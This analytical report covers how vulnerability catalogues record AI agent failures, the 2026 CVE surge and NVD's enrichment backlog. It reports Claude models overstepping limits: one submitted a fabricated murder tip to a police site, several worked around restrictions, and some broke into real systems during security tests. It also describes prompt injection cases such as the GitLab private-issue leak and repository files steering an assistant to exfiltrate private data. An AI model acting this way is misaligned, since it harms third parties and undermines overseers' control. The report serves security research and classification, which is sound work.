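ATLAS can add a technique in any month, while OWASP has published three editions of its language-model list in three years. But OWASP listed both prompt injection and memory poisoning before ATLAS did. A group of practitioners like OWASP's can agree that a broad risk matters before anyone has written up a case, while ATLAS is quicker to describe new variations once there are cases to draw on.

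ATLAS and OWASP also have different standards of evidence. An ATLAS technique needs at least a successful experiment, and its label shows whether there is stronger evidence. OWASP's contributors can include a risk because they expect it to matter. Incident data now affects the ranking of OWASP's language-model list, but an entry has no label showing whether anyone has seen the problem in practice.

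OWASP's numbers are much less stable because they are ranks. Excessive agency was LLM08 in 2023, LLM06 in the 2025 edition and LLM03 in 2026. LLM03 previously meant supply chain risks, so the number is ambiguous without a year. The reference page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* ties a maturity model for agent security to LLM06:2025 and LLM07:2025. Those labels still identify the right risks, but changing only the year to 2026 would make them refer to the wrong ones. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) lists LLM07:2025, "System Prompt Leakage", as LLM08, with the new name "Hidden Context Exposure".

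The numbering differs even more across OWASP's documents. Manipulating an agent's goals is threat 6 in the February 2025 guide, first in the agentic Top 10, and last in the scoring system's own list of ten core risks. OWASP publishes mappings between its lists, and the 2026 language-model edition also maps its risks to ATLAS and CWE, so a careful user can translate between them.

MITRE and OWASP treat outdated entries differently, as shown by their entries on plugins, an early name for the tools that language models use. In September 2025 MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and recorded the old name in its release notes, so a company with old reports about plugins can find the current entry. OWASP listed "Insecure Plugin Design" as LLM07 in 2023, but the next edition left it out and gave its number to system prompt leakage. The old edition is still available,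 but software that looks up LLM07 in the new one will find an unrelated risk and can't detect the mistake from the number alone.

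## Which agent failures the catalogues cover and which they miss

The catalogues cover some agent failures far better than others. In one real case, an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private discussion on GitLab. In another, an agent sent the police a false tip about a murder, though nobody had attacked it. Nearly every catalogue covers the GitLab leak, but only the OWASP lists clearly cover the false tip.

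### A leak in GitLab

GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and discuss it in "issues", some of which are private. A researcher with the username joaxcar found that prompt injection could expose the contents of a private issue, and reported this through the company's bug bounty programme. GitLab, which is authorised to assign CVE identifiers, reserved CVE-2024-3303 in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025.

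The record from GitLab (2025) lists what a scanner needs, which is the three ranges of affected versions, the earliest starting at 16.0, and the three versions that fix the flaw. It classifies the weakness as CWE-1427, an entry MITRE only added in November 2024. If GitLab had published the record when it reserved the record's identifier, it would probably have had to use a broader label such as command injection.

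The severity score of 6.4 reflects that the attack is difficult, that the attacker needs an account, and that another user has to do something for it to work. This last condition suggests that the attack is indirect injection, which is T1698 in ATT&CK and AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS. ATT&CK probably wouldn't list the case as an example, though, because CISA recorded no exploitation.

Even this case has inconsistent labels. A copy of NVD's change history, *CVE-2024-3303*, shows that in August 2025 NVD added the label "NVD-CWE-noinfo", which it uses when it lacks the information to assign a weakness type. This may be because GitLab had tagged both of the record's links as requiring permission to view. Someone who counts prompt injection flaws by NVD's labels alone will miss this one.

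### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, in an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, calls the result a fabricated eyewitness account. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

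Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it shouldn't have. The company considers the impact of all the cases in the report minimal and attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Persistence doesn't explain the false tip very well, because the form was open to the public and filling it in was a plausible way to carry out the task.

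CVE doesn't cover the false tip the model sent to the police. The police website accepted a message from the public, as it should. The model behaved badly, but it didn't give an attacker access or let anyone break a security policy. A false tip makes police records slightly less reliable, but anyone could send one by hand.

ATT&CK and ATLAS don't fit either, because both define a technique by what an adversary does. An analyst could call Claude the adversary, but it was carrying out a task its own developer had set.

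CWE can describe part of the problem. If the test didn't need to submit forms on live websites, the test program gave the model more privileges than necessary (CWE-250). An analyst might also use CWE-1426, which covers failing to check a model's output. But both labels describe flaws in the test program, not the model's invention of evidence.

OWASP's lists have the most suitable entries because they include failures that involve no attacker. On the agentic list, the tip could fall under "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" or "Rogue Agents". Tool misuse seems closer, since the agent used a legitimate form in a harmful way while roughly following its instructions.

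| Catalogue | GitLab leak | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2024-3303 | No entry possible without a vulnerable product |
| CWE | CWE-1427 | CWE-250 or CWE-1426, for the test program |
| ATT&CK | Probably T1698 | None, because there was no adversary |
| ATLAS | Probably AML.T0051.001 | None, because there was no adversary |
| OWASP language-model list | Prompt injection; disclosure of sensitive information | Excessive agency |
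| OWASP agentic list | ASI01 | ASI02 or ASI10 |

Anthropic responded by changing how it trains its models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. These measures are sensible, but other companies can't install them the way they could install GitLab's update. A company that runs its own web agent on Haiku 4.5 might have the same problem, and there is no CVE identifier to alert it.

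### When the agent is the intruder

More serious failures can also happen without an outside attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

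ATT&CK can describe the individual steps of such a break-in, since a victim's logs look much the same whoever is responsible. Its entries for groups and campaigns are less suitable because they are written for intrusions that have an aim. Here the testers wanted to attack a simulation, which would have been harmless if the configuration had been correct. CWE might describe the configuration mistake. An analyst would need both catalogues to explain what happened, but neither has an entry for a model that keeps attacking a system when it should have detected that the system was real.

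Security research also concentrates on attackers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, identifies 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation. It describes only two, CalBench and MAGPIE, as having no explicit attacker, and both test privacy. Some of the other 42 may include accidental failures, because the survey counts tests of "an attack or failure" together. Even so, a catalogue that relies on published research will probably have far more evidence about attacks than accidents.

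### Why agent failures are hard to record

One difficulty is that an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that were outside the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

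Suppose that nine in 43 is the true rate and that each run is independent. The chance of seeing nothing wrong in five runs is then:

`(34 ÷ 43)^5 ≈ 0.31`

After ten runs it is still about 0.10. One tester could therefore reasonably conclude that the model is safe, while another tester using the same model finds the problem right away. A CVE record has no standard field for how often a failure occurs.

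Finding the affected version can also be difficult. GitLab's record lists versions of GitLab but doesn't name the language model behind the feature. If a company connects a different model to the same version of a product, the success rate of an injection may change. Tools cause a similar problem because they can change while the agent's own software stays the same. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes a threat called a "rug pull", in which an MCP tool changes its behaviour after someone has checked it.

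Repairs are often incomplete as well. Blocking one injection doesn't stop a reworded one, and removing the tool the injection used may make the agent useless. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with patches that AI agents wrote for known flaws. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both.

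The last difficulty is that harm can come from a series of actions that are each permitted. Shen and colleagues describe an attack from early 2025 in which attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of these files, it followed instructions in the file to use a second tool, which sent out data from private repositories. The first tool was supposed to read files, and the second was presumably allowed to send data. CVE counts flaws separately if developers can fix them independently, but it is hard to say which part needed fixing here. ATLAS handles this better because its case studies record an attack as a sequence of techniques.

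### Scoring the frameworks

Several groups have tried to measure how much the catalogues miss. In the largest comparison, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems with several agents. Each framework gets a score from 1 to 3 for each threat, and its coverage is the share of threats for which it scores 2 or 3.

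| Framework | Scored 2 or 3 | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic work | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage of the 16. But only a score of 3 means direct guidance, and OWASP scores 3 on about 28 of the 193 threats and ATLAS on about 19. Someone who wants instructions for a particular threat would therefore find both less complete than their coverage figures suggest.

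Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. This can't be true under the same definition of coverage, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all threats must cover at least that share in at least one category. They may have meant coverage with a score of 3.

The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, the category for agents' unpredictable behaviour, averaging 1.231. The lowest possible score is 1, so at most 23% of the ratings in that category were 2 or higher. This fits with how hard it is to record a failure that happens in nine runs out of 43.

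The list of threats is the weakest part of the study. The researchers wrote a long technical description of agent systems and had a generative AI model suggest what could go wrong, which produced about 1,700 candidate threats. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the initial review. In describing their method, the researchers don't identify who scored the frameworks or say whether a second person checked the scores.

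The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of single systems, and the researchers wanted to avoid repeating what NIST had already covered. This was bound to lower the scores of older frameworks. Some of the results also aren't really security threats. In one example, a company's agents store customer feedback in separate databases, so nobody notices that refund requests pass through too many agents. The company should fix that, but there is little reason for ATLAS to include it.

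*MCP-38* is more careful about evidence. Shen and colleagues went through the MCP specification and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each point. They compared the candidate threats with existing frameworks, then kept only those that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in practice, which left 38 categories. They rate coverage of these categories as "partial" in both OWASP lists and "indirect" in ATT&CK, and find none in NIST's AI risk management framework.

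Shen and colleagues' comparison table leaves out ATLAS and CWE, which makes the gap in existing frameworks' coverage look larger. One of their 38 categories is command injection, which CWE already describes in detail. Another is poisoned tool descriptions, which they say ATT&CK could only record as a supply chain compromise, but ATLAS now has a technique for tampering with an agent's tools. They also gave new numbers only to threats that existing frameworks covered partly or not at all, so they were likely to find those frameworks incomplete.

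Companies that publish their own frameworks have an interest in finding gaps in others. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares Cisco's framework with ATLAS, OWASP and others on seven points, and gives Cisco's a "yes" on all of them. It gives ATLAS a "no" for systems with several agents or tools, although MITRE had added techniques about agents' tools to ATLAS three months earlier.

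One useful difference in Cisco's framework is that it combines security with the safety of what a model produces, so it could in principle cover the false police tip. But its technical part starts from attackers' goals, and its safety part lists kinds of harmful content. An analyst could probably record the invented testimony as harmful content, but would find it harder to record the agent's decision to send it.

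### Old weaknesses in new products

Many security specialists would dispute that agents need so many new categories, because they think most reported agent vulnerabilities are familiar mistakes in new products. MITRE's CWE editors and NVIDIA hold versions of this view, and studies of published vulnerabilities give it considerable support.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched CVE for flaws involving MCP disclosed up to February 2026. The search returned 119 records, but many used "MCP" to mean something else, such as a chip component, and only 24 remained after checking. Seven were command injection, five were path traversal and four let an attacker run code remotely. In 18 of the 24, a program had failed to check its input properly.

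One example is Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the program developers use to track changes to code. The server passed arguments from the agent straight into Git commands, so an attacker who controlled an argument could run their own commands. The attacker might gain that control through prompt injection, but the flaw was the old mistake of trusting input. Anthropic fixed it with an ordinary update, which works whether the argument comes from a person or a model.

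The study can't show whether the mix of flaws is changing as agents become more capable, because its sample of 24 is small and many of its dates are imprecise. Fourteen of the records appear under January 2025, mainly because many sources gave only the year.

Ma and colleagues examined a larger set. They took 230 open-source components from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI, and collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in them from three public databases. Five researchers then checked whether a language model was a necessary part of each attack:

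| Group | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to language models | 2,772 |
| In language-model software, but the attack doesn't need a model | 75 |
| The attack needs a language model | 41 |

Attacks that need a model make up 1.4% of everything Ma and colleagues collected, but 35% of the 116 flaws they considered related to language models. Either figure could be quoted as the share of "AI vulnerabilities" that are new. They also cite an earlier dataset of flaws from 2008 to 2025 in which only 11 of 1,229 cases required a model. These low shares fit the view that most of the flaws are old ones.

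Four established weaknesses account for 27 of the 41 cases: code injection, SQL injection, command injection and the general class for injection. But in these attacks the model itself can write the dangerous code or query. In Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, an attacker could get an agent to write a malicious expression, which the program then ran (CVE-2025-46725). The code injection label correctly describes the last step but doesn't show that a model wrote the code, so a search for flaws involving language models could miss the case.

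These flaws also seem to be more dangerous. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 were rated critical, a higher share than in their comparison groups. The exact difference isn't reliable, because their abstract and main text disagree about it and bug bounties may attract reports of severe flaws. The flaws were also harder to repair, with an average success rate 10.8% lower than for conventional flaws across 20 combinations of repair agent and model. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, which is no longer among the strongest, so current models may do better.

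Unlike these records, research on agents has focused mainly on what enters the model, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers published from 2023 to 2025, and about 66% dealt mainly with such inputs. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with what the agent does afterwards, such as misusing tools or running injected code. Yet in 20 of Ma and colleagues' 41 cases, the harm came from running code or expressions that a model had written. People who emphasise old weaknesses are probably right that developers would gain a lot from securing the step where this code runs, which they can do without solving prompt injection.

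But vulnerability databases can't show that the catalogues have few gaps. Ma and colleagues studied open-source components, so their sample excluded flaws in companies' hosted agents. The study by He and colleagues included only flaws that already had CVE identifiers. Neither study could have included the false police tip. The coverage studies have roughly the opposite bias, because Nguyen and colleagues, like Shen and colleagues, built their list partly by looking for threats that existing frameworks lacked.

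A fairer measurement would start with what agents did and then try to classify it. Anthropic did something similar after finding the fourth break-in. It scanned about 481 million of its own transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed enough signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. None of the four involved an outside attacker, but the transcripts came largely from Anthropic's own tests and training, where outside attackers would rarely appear. They don't show how often attacks and accidents happen to the agents that customers use.

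## What happens when reports outrun the people who classify them

A catalogue with a good entry for a new threat can still produce wrong counts if records are labelled wrongly or not at all, as with NVD's label for the GitLab leak. In 2026 the number of new CVE records more than doubled, and the US agency that used to check every record stopped trying to check them all.

### What analysts add to a record

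NVD copies each new CVE record within about an hour of publication. Its analysts, who work for a contractor, then "enrich" the record. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), they add a severity score, a CWE label, links to public sources, and the affected products and versions in a standard machine-readable format. Severity scores and product names take up about 80% of their time.

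Different people depend on different parts of a record. A scanner can match a shop's copy of WowStore to a record only if the scanner and the record use the same name for the product, and researchers who count a kind of flaw need the right CWE label.

CISA has run a second enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, since May 2024. It adds most of the same information, plus the judgements on exploitation, automation and control that appear in the WowStore record. CISA stopped adding product names in December 2024, partly because the work took so long, which left NIST as the only government source for them. The two agencies didn't coordinate, and by the end of 2025 they had duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

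### How NVD fell behind

NVD's analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when NIST let their contract lapse. NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor, because a larger company had bought the old one and the contract was open only to small businesses. It signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team wasn't fully trained until November.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The Office of Inspector General calculated that meeting that deadline required processing about 6,200 records a month, and that even a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have processed about 5,300. The analysts never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

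NVD was also late with some urgent records. The inspectors checked 226 flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and NVD had taken longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of them. The inspectors set the one-weekday standard themselves, but delays matter because federal agencies have only two weeks to fix such flaws.

The inspectors also questioned whether NIST needed to score every flaw itself. When their own specialists scored 69 flaws twice, the two results were identical for only eight. This count probably overstates the disagreement, since two people can differ on one component of a score and still agree that a flaw is serious. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and double-check every score.

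### What NIST stopped doing in April 2026

NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would enrich only priority records. Its analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but had still fallen further behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth of NIST said at a conference that day (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

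A record now gets priority if the flaw is on CISA's exploited list, affects software that the federal government uses, or affects "critical software". Everything else stays in NVD with the status "Lowest Priority". NIST gave the old backlog a similar status. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when a CNA has supplied one. Users can ask for a particular record by email.

The definition of critical software comes from a 2021 executive order. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the categories, which include operating systems, web browsers, container environments, and programs that manage identities and passwords. None is specifically for AI agents, models or the tools that connect them. An agent built into a browser might qualify as part of the browser. NIST would probably enrich the record of a flaw in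 a standalone agent such as OpenClaw, or in an MCP server, only if attackers exploited the flaw or a federal agency used the product.

Few flaws qualify because they are known to have been exploited. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities between January and 27 November, or about one for every 330 CVE records published from January to November.

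NIST's choice is defensible for patching, because a flaw in an operating system usually affects far more people than one in a new agent. But it works less well for keeping a taxonomy current. A new kind of weakness is likely to appear first in new products that attackers haven't reached yet, and NIST now leaves the records for those products alone, so the CNA's label stands even if it is wrong.

### More than 100,000 records in a year

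The pressure on NVD has grown a great deal since April. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026):

| Month in 2026 | New CVE records | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 |

At their 2025 pace, NVD's analysts couldn't have enriched even November's high and critical records. The total for January to November was 106,057, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025.

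In September, the 2026 CVE count passed two forecasts for the full year. The inspectors had projected in May that the total would pass 60,000, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported a slightly higher forecast in June. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 on November 13 and the website CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning.

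Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI, which is plausible but hard to confirm. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, about 3% of the records published in the first half of 2026, but many finders may not mention that they used AI. Some of the growth also comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding records for old flaws.

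These are mostly flaws that AI helped to find, rather than flaws in AI products. A model that finds an SQL injection in a web shop creates more work for analysts, but the weakness is still CWE-89 and the catalogue needs no new entry. VulnCheck separately reports that attackers have exploited flaws in agents, AI gateways and tools for building models. Records of such flaws are a tiny part of the total. The 29 that cited CWE-1427 by mid-November are about three in every 10,000 of the year's records. But they wait in the same queue as all the others, so a surge in ordinary flaws can delay the labels that would show whether agents have a new problem.

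### Whether the growth is a catastrophe

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's 30 July 2026 online forum on AI-enabled discovery. Many survey respondents said that AI had increased their workload, and some reported at least ten times as many incoming reports. They described duplicates, false positives, and long, polished reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Many also found AI useful for drafting records and reproducing flaws, but open-source maintainers in particular said automation had barely reduced their manual work. A few people had noticed no meaningful change. The organisers called the survey a beta test, and people with a growing backlog were probably more likely to attend.

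Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security disagreed with the alarm in his talk "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He argued that CVE exists to name flaws, so a longer list mostly means more organisations are finding and documenting them. Only a small fraction of flaws need urgent action. He thinks words like "tsunami" lead managers and defenders to respond badly, and would rather measure how many flaws attackers exploit and how many get fixed.

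Data on exploitation partly supports him. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers found a 105% rise in published vulnerabilities in a year, but only a 37% rise in additions to CISA's exploited list. However, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%, but at that rate the number of exploited flaws still doubles when the total doubles.

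Gamblin's argument works better for defenders than for the people who maintain catalogues. A company can ignore most of the 100,000 records, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) likewise recommends setting priorities by exploitation, exposure and business impact. But someone has to examine each record to know whether it is among the few that matter. Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, told the forum that findings still must pass human review before they become CVE records. AI speeds up discovery, so reviewers have to choose which reports to handle first.

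Some companies are trying to avoid that choice. Chris Nims of Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. His company has AI write the fixes and a person review them, and about 80% need no changes. The fixes help the company's own systems, but they don't give anyone else a correctly labelled record.

### How accurate the labels are

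Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, audited the weakness labels on 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026. They chose vulnerabilities with public fixes because the changed code shows the mistake, whereas a description often gives only its consequences.

Their tool uses language models in two stages. The first model summarises a flaw under fixed headings, such as its root cause and the security property it breaks. It compares that summary with summaries of 842 CWE entries in the same format and chooses the best match without seeing NVD's label. A model from a different company then compares the two labels with the evidence:

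| Verdict | Share of records |
|---|---|
| NVD's label is the same as the tool's | 49.70% |
| NVD's label differs but is defensible | 31.37% |
| The evidence contradicts NVD's label | 3.63% |
| NVD's label is right and the tool's is wrong | 15.30% |

Two of the researchers then checked all 564 records in the third group by hand and confirmed that 434 were mislabelled, or 2.8% of the whole sample. So 77% of the tool's flags were correct, compared with 98% in an earlier test. The drop is unsurprising because half the records in the test had wrong labels, while few in NVD do, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags there.

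Vague labels are much more common than wrong ones. About 16% of the records had a CWE entry that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labelling, such as "Improper Input Validation" (CWE-20), which gives a developer very little information. The most common outright error was to record a consequence as the cause. One program could reuse a number that its encryption needed to be unique, which allowed an attacker to recover a key. The label described the resulting exposure of sensitive information, so anyone studying that encryption mistake would miss the case.

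In one confirmed error, NVD added a command injection label to a flaw that involved no command (CVE-2024-25639). An AI application displayed text from untrusted documents without sanitizing it, so a prompt injection could plant a script in the page. The CNA correctly labelled the flaw as cross-site scripting. Command injection is the parent class of CWE's prompt injection entry, so the NVD analyst may have been trying to record the prompt injection. Anyone who counts command injection flaws will still include a case that doesn't belong.

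The sample also contains 102 flaws in OpenClaw. The evidence contradicted only one of their labels, and 44% matched exactly, so the labels for this agent were about as good as those for other software. But as the Langroid flaw showed, even a correct label can leave out the model's role in an attack.

Nong and colleagues write that contradicted labels have become more common, rising from roughly 1–3% in 2017–2018 to 3–6% since 2021. The trend is less clear in their yearly figures, where the rate peaked at 6.1% in 2019 and was 3.1% in 2026, lower than in 2023. The backlog hasn't obviously made labels less accurate, but a study of existing labels can't measure the harm from records that have no label.

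Label quality varied most by which organisation assigned the identifier. Wordfence's labels matched exactly in 84% of cases and GitHub's in 46%. Wordfence probably benefits from handling WordPress add-ons, whose typical flaws, such as SQL injection, are easier to label. Critical flaws were labelled no better than medium ones.

### Language models as classifiers

On 100 flaws with clear labels, the audit tool chose the exact CWE entry 85% of the time. Given the initial sources and a single prompt, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 74% and GPT-5.4-mini scored 46%. The audit tool also used GPT-5.4-mini to choose its labels, so gathering evidence and comparing candidates one by one made more difference than using a stronger model. Newer models may do better, but real records are harder than this test, which excluded every ambiguous case.

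Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the July forum that models are better at detecting vulnerable code than at naming the weakness. They often choose the wrong weakness within the right family, so he would use them to narrow the options. His reference labels came from NVD, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been errors in those labels.

MITRE has already used a model this way for its 2025 ranking of dangerous weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) reports that automated checks flagged 9,468 of the 39,080 records because their labels were too abstract or didn't fit the keywords in their descriptions. A tool by Chris Madden of Yahoo suggested more specific labels, and MITRE sent the records to the 281 CNAs that had published them. The CNAs confirmed or corrected only 2,459. MITRE's staff reviewed some of the rest, but there were still too few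 human reviewers, even with a model suggesting labels first. MITRE considered the suggestions a good starting point in certain cases, but doesn't say how many the reviewers accepted.

For the 2025 ranking, MITRE also stopped converting labels to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses that NVD typically uses. Previously, it replaced a label outside that set with the nearest broader label in the set, or dropped it if none existed. A new weakness could therefore have its own CWE entry and correct labels from CNAs, and still not appear in the ranking.

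At the audit tool's average of seven cents a record, labelling all of November's records automatically would have cost about $1,200, assuming that the others took no more work than the open-source ones. Seven or eight full-time analysts could also have labelled them by hand, working at the median of 4.2 minutes per record that three people with security knowledge took when they already had the evidence. NVD spends far more time on product names and severity scores than on CWE labels, so automating the labels alone would save at most about a fifth of the work.

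AI models can't yet reliably replace people in scoring severity either. When the inspectors repeated their scoring test with an AI model, they found a similar level of inconsistency. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that models do better when they rate each component of a score against set criteria than when they produce a number directly.

### Letting AI companies assign identifiers

The CVE Program also wants the companies behind the strongest models to do more of the classification themselves. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which these companies can assign identifiers to flaws their models find in other people's products.

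A person has to validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence. It must also give a complete CWE label for the type of flaw, which the general rules now let a CNA leave blank. The company should propose a fix where feasible. It should not assign an identifier if an attacker could reach the flaw only in a setup that is unsupported or has no real security relevance.

The AI company must check who is responsible for a product before assigning an identifier. If the supplier is a CNA, it decides whether to assign one. If the supplier uses another CNA, the company must work with that CNA. Any other supplier can choose a CNA, but if no CNA has assigned an identifier and published a record after 72 hours, the AI company may do so. Three days is short for a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings, especially if several reports arrive at once. The company must still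 notify the maintainer before disclosure and, where it can, avoid exposing users to unpatched flaws.

These terms put the work of checking on the organisations with the most resources to do it. They would do little to slow the current surge, because VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVE records up to 9 November, less than half a percent of the year's total. The pilot could matter more later. By VulnCheck's mid-year count, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in widely used software, but only 126 had become published CVE records. If most of the rest turn out to be real vulnerabilities, they would add more records than CVE published in all of November.

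## Who pays for the catalogues and who decides what goes in

CVE, CWE and NVD have all been short of people to review new material. CISA pays for CVE and CWE through a contract with MITRE, and in April 2025 that contract came within about a day of running out. The argument that followed showed that CVE's board didn't know what the contract required.

### Five catalogues compared

| Catalogue | Who pays | Who runs it | Board or groups | Who may propose a change | Who may refuse it | New versions |
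|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CISA | MITRE, with several hundred CNAs | Board of 24 | Anyone can report a flaw | The CNA, then a Root if the flaw is public | Records daily; rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| CWE | CISA | MITRE | Working groups, including a cross-domain group since September 2026 | Anyone | MITRE | A few times a year |
| ATT&CK | MITRE, which works mainly for the US government | MITRE | MITRE's analysts, with outside contributors | Anyone with evidence of real use | MITRE | April and October |
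| ATLAS | MITRE, with companies supporting joint projects | MITRE | Secure AI project | Anyone | MITRE | Monthly |
| OWASP lists | Members, donors and sponsoring companies | Volunteers in the OWASP foundation | Project leaders and a review board | Any contributor | Project leaders, guided by votes and reviewers | Three language-model lists in three years; one agentic list |

MITRE runs four of the five catalogues. It has handed most decisions about individual CVE entries to other organisations, but proposals for CWE, ATT&CK or ATLAS have to wait for MITRE's own staff.

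The CVE board's powers are less clear. It approved the 2024 rules for CNAs three months before they took effect, and in August 2026 it was still settling policy details, such as what happens to unused identifiers when a CNA leaves. But MITRE has the final say over how the programme runs, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

The CVE Program's August board minutes list three members from CISA, one from NIST, one from MITRE and eight from technology companies, including Microsoft, Red Hat and CrowdStrike. Several others are listed without an employer. No member is listed as representing OpenAI, Anthropic or any government outside the United States, although the main item at the meeting was the pilot that lets AI companies assign identifiers.

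### The contract that nearly lapsed

In April 2025 MITRE warned that the government might not renew its contract, which paid for the CVE website and about a dozen analysts. A sudden shutdown looked possible for about a day, until CISA used an option in the contract to extend it. The Stack reported that the extension was for only 11 months.

Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, denied in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that money had been short. He called the problem a "contract administration issue" that CISA had resolved before the contract lapsed. This is plausible, since Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes delays at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, as a common problem for federal cybersecurity contracts at the time. But failing to sign the contract would still have stopped the work, even if the money was available.

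The board had no warning. Katie Noble, a board member who works for Intel, told the RSAC security conference in 2026 that members had no part in the funding or the contract. They had believed their votes set the programme's direction, until someone told them they were "simply an advisory panel".

The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*, from September 2025, reports that board members asked to see the terms of MITRE's $57.8 million contract but had received no answer about the work it covered, the payments or the oversight. The total doesn't show what CVE alone costs, because MITRE also runs CWE and other projects under the same contract.

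On 21 January 2026 the board heard there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the extension was due to end. CSO Online reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE had apparently moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member, said CVE had previously competed with other projects for leftover money.

The terms of CISA's contract with MITRE stayed secret. One board member repeatedly asked for the contract at meetings, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request went unanswered. There may be ordinary reasons to keep prices confidential, but the board could learn much of what it wanted to know from a list of tasks and deadlines. Without that list, members can't tell, for example, whether CISA is paying for guidance on AI flaws or whether MITRE is late in delivering it.

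The new arrangement did not reassure Noble. She had heard that the annual renewals would go more smoothly, but the US government still provided all the money, and she saw little difference from April 2025. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik, by contrast, told a conference in August that the programme was financially sound (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Their views differ partly because they were considering different risks, since a protected budget line makes an accidental lapse less likely but doesn't help if a later administration decides to stop paying.

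### CISA as steward

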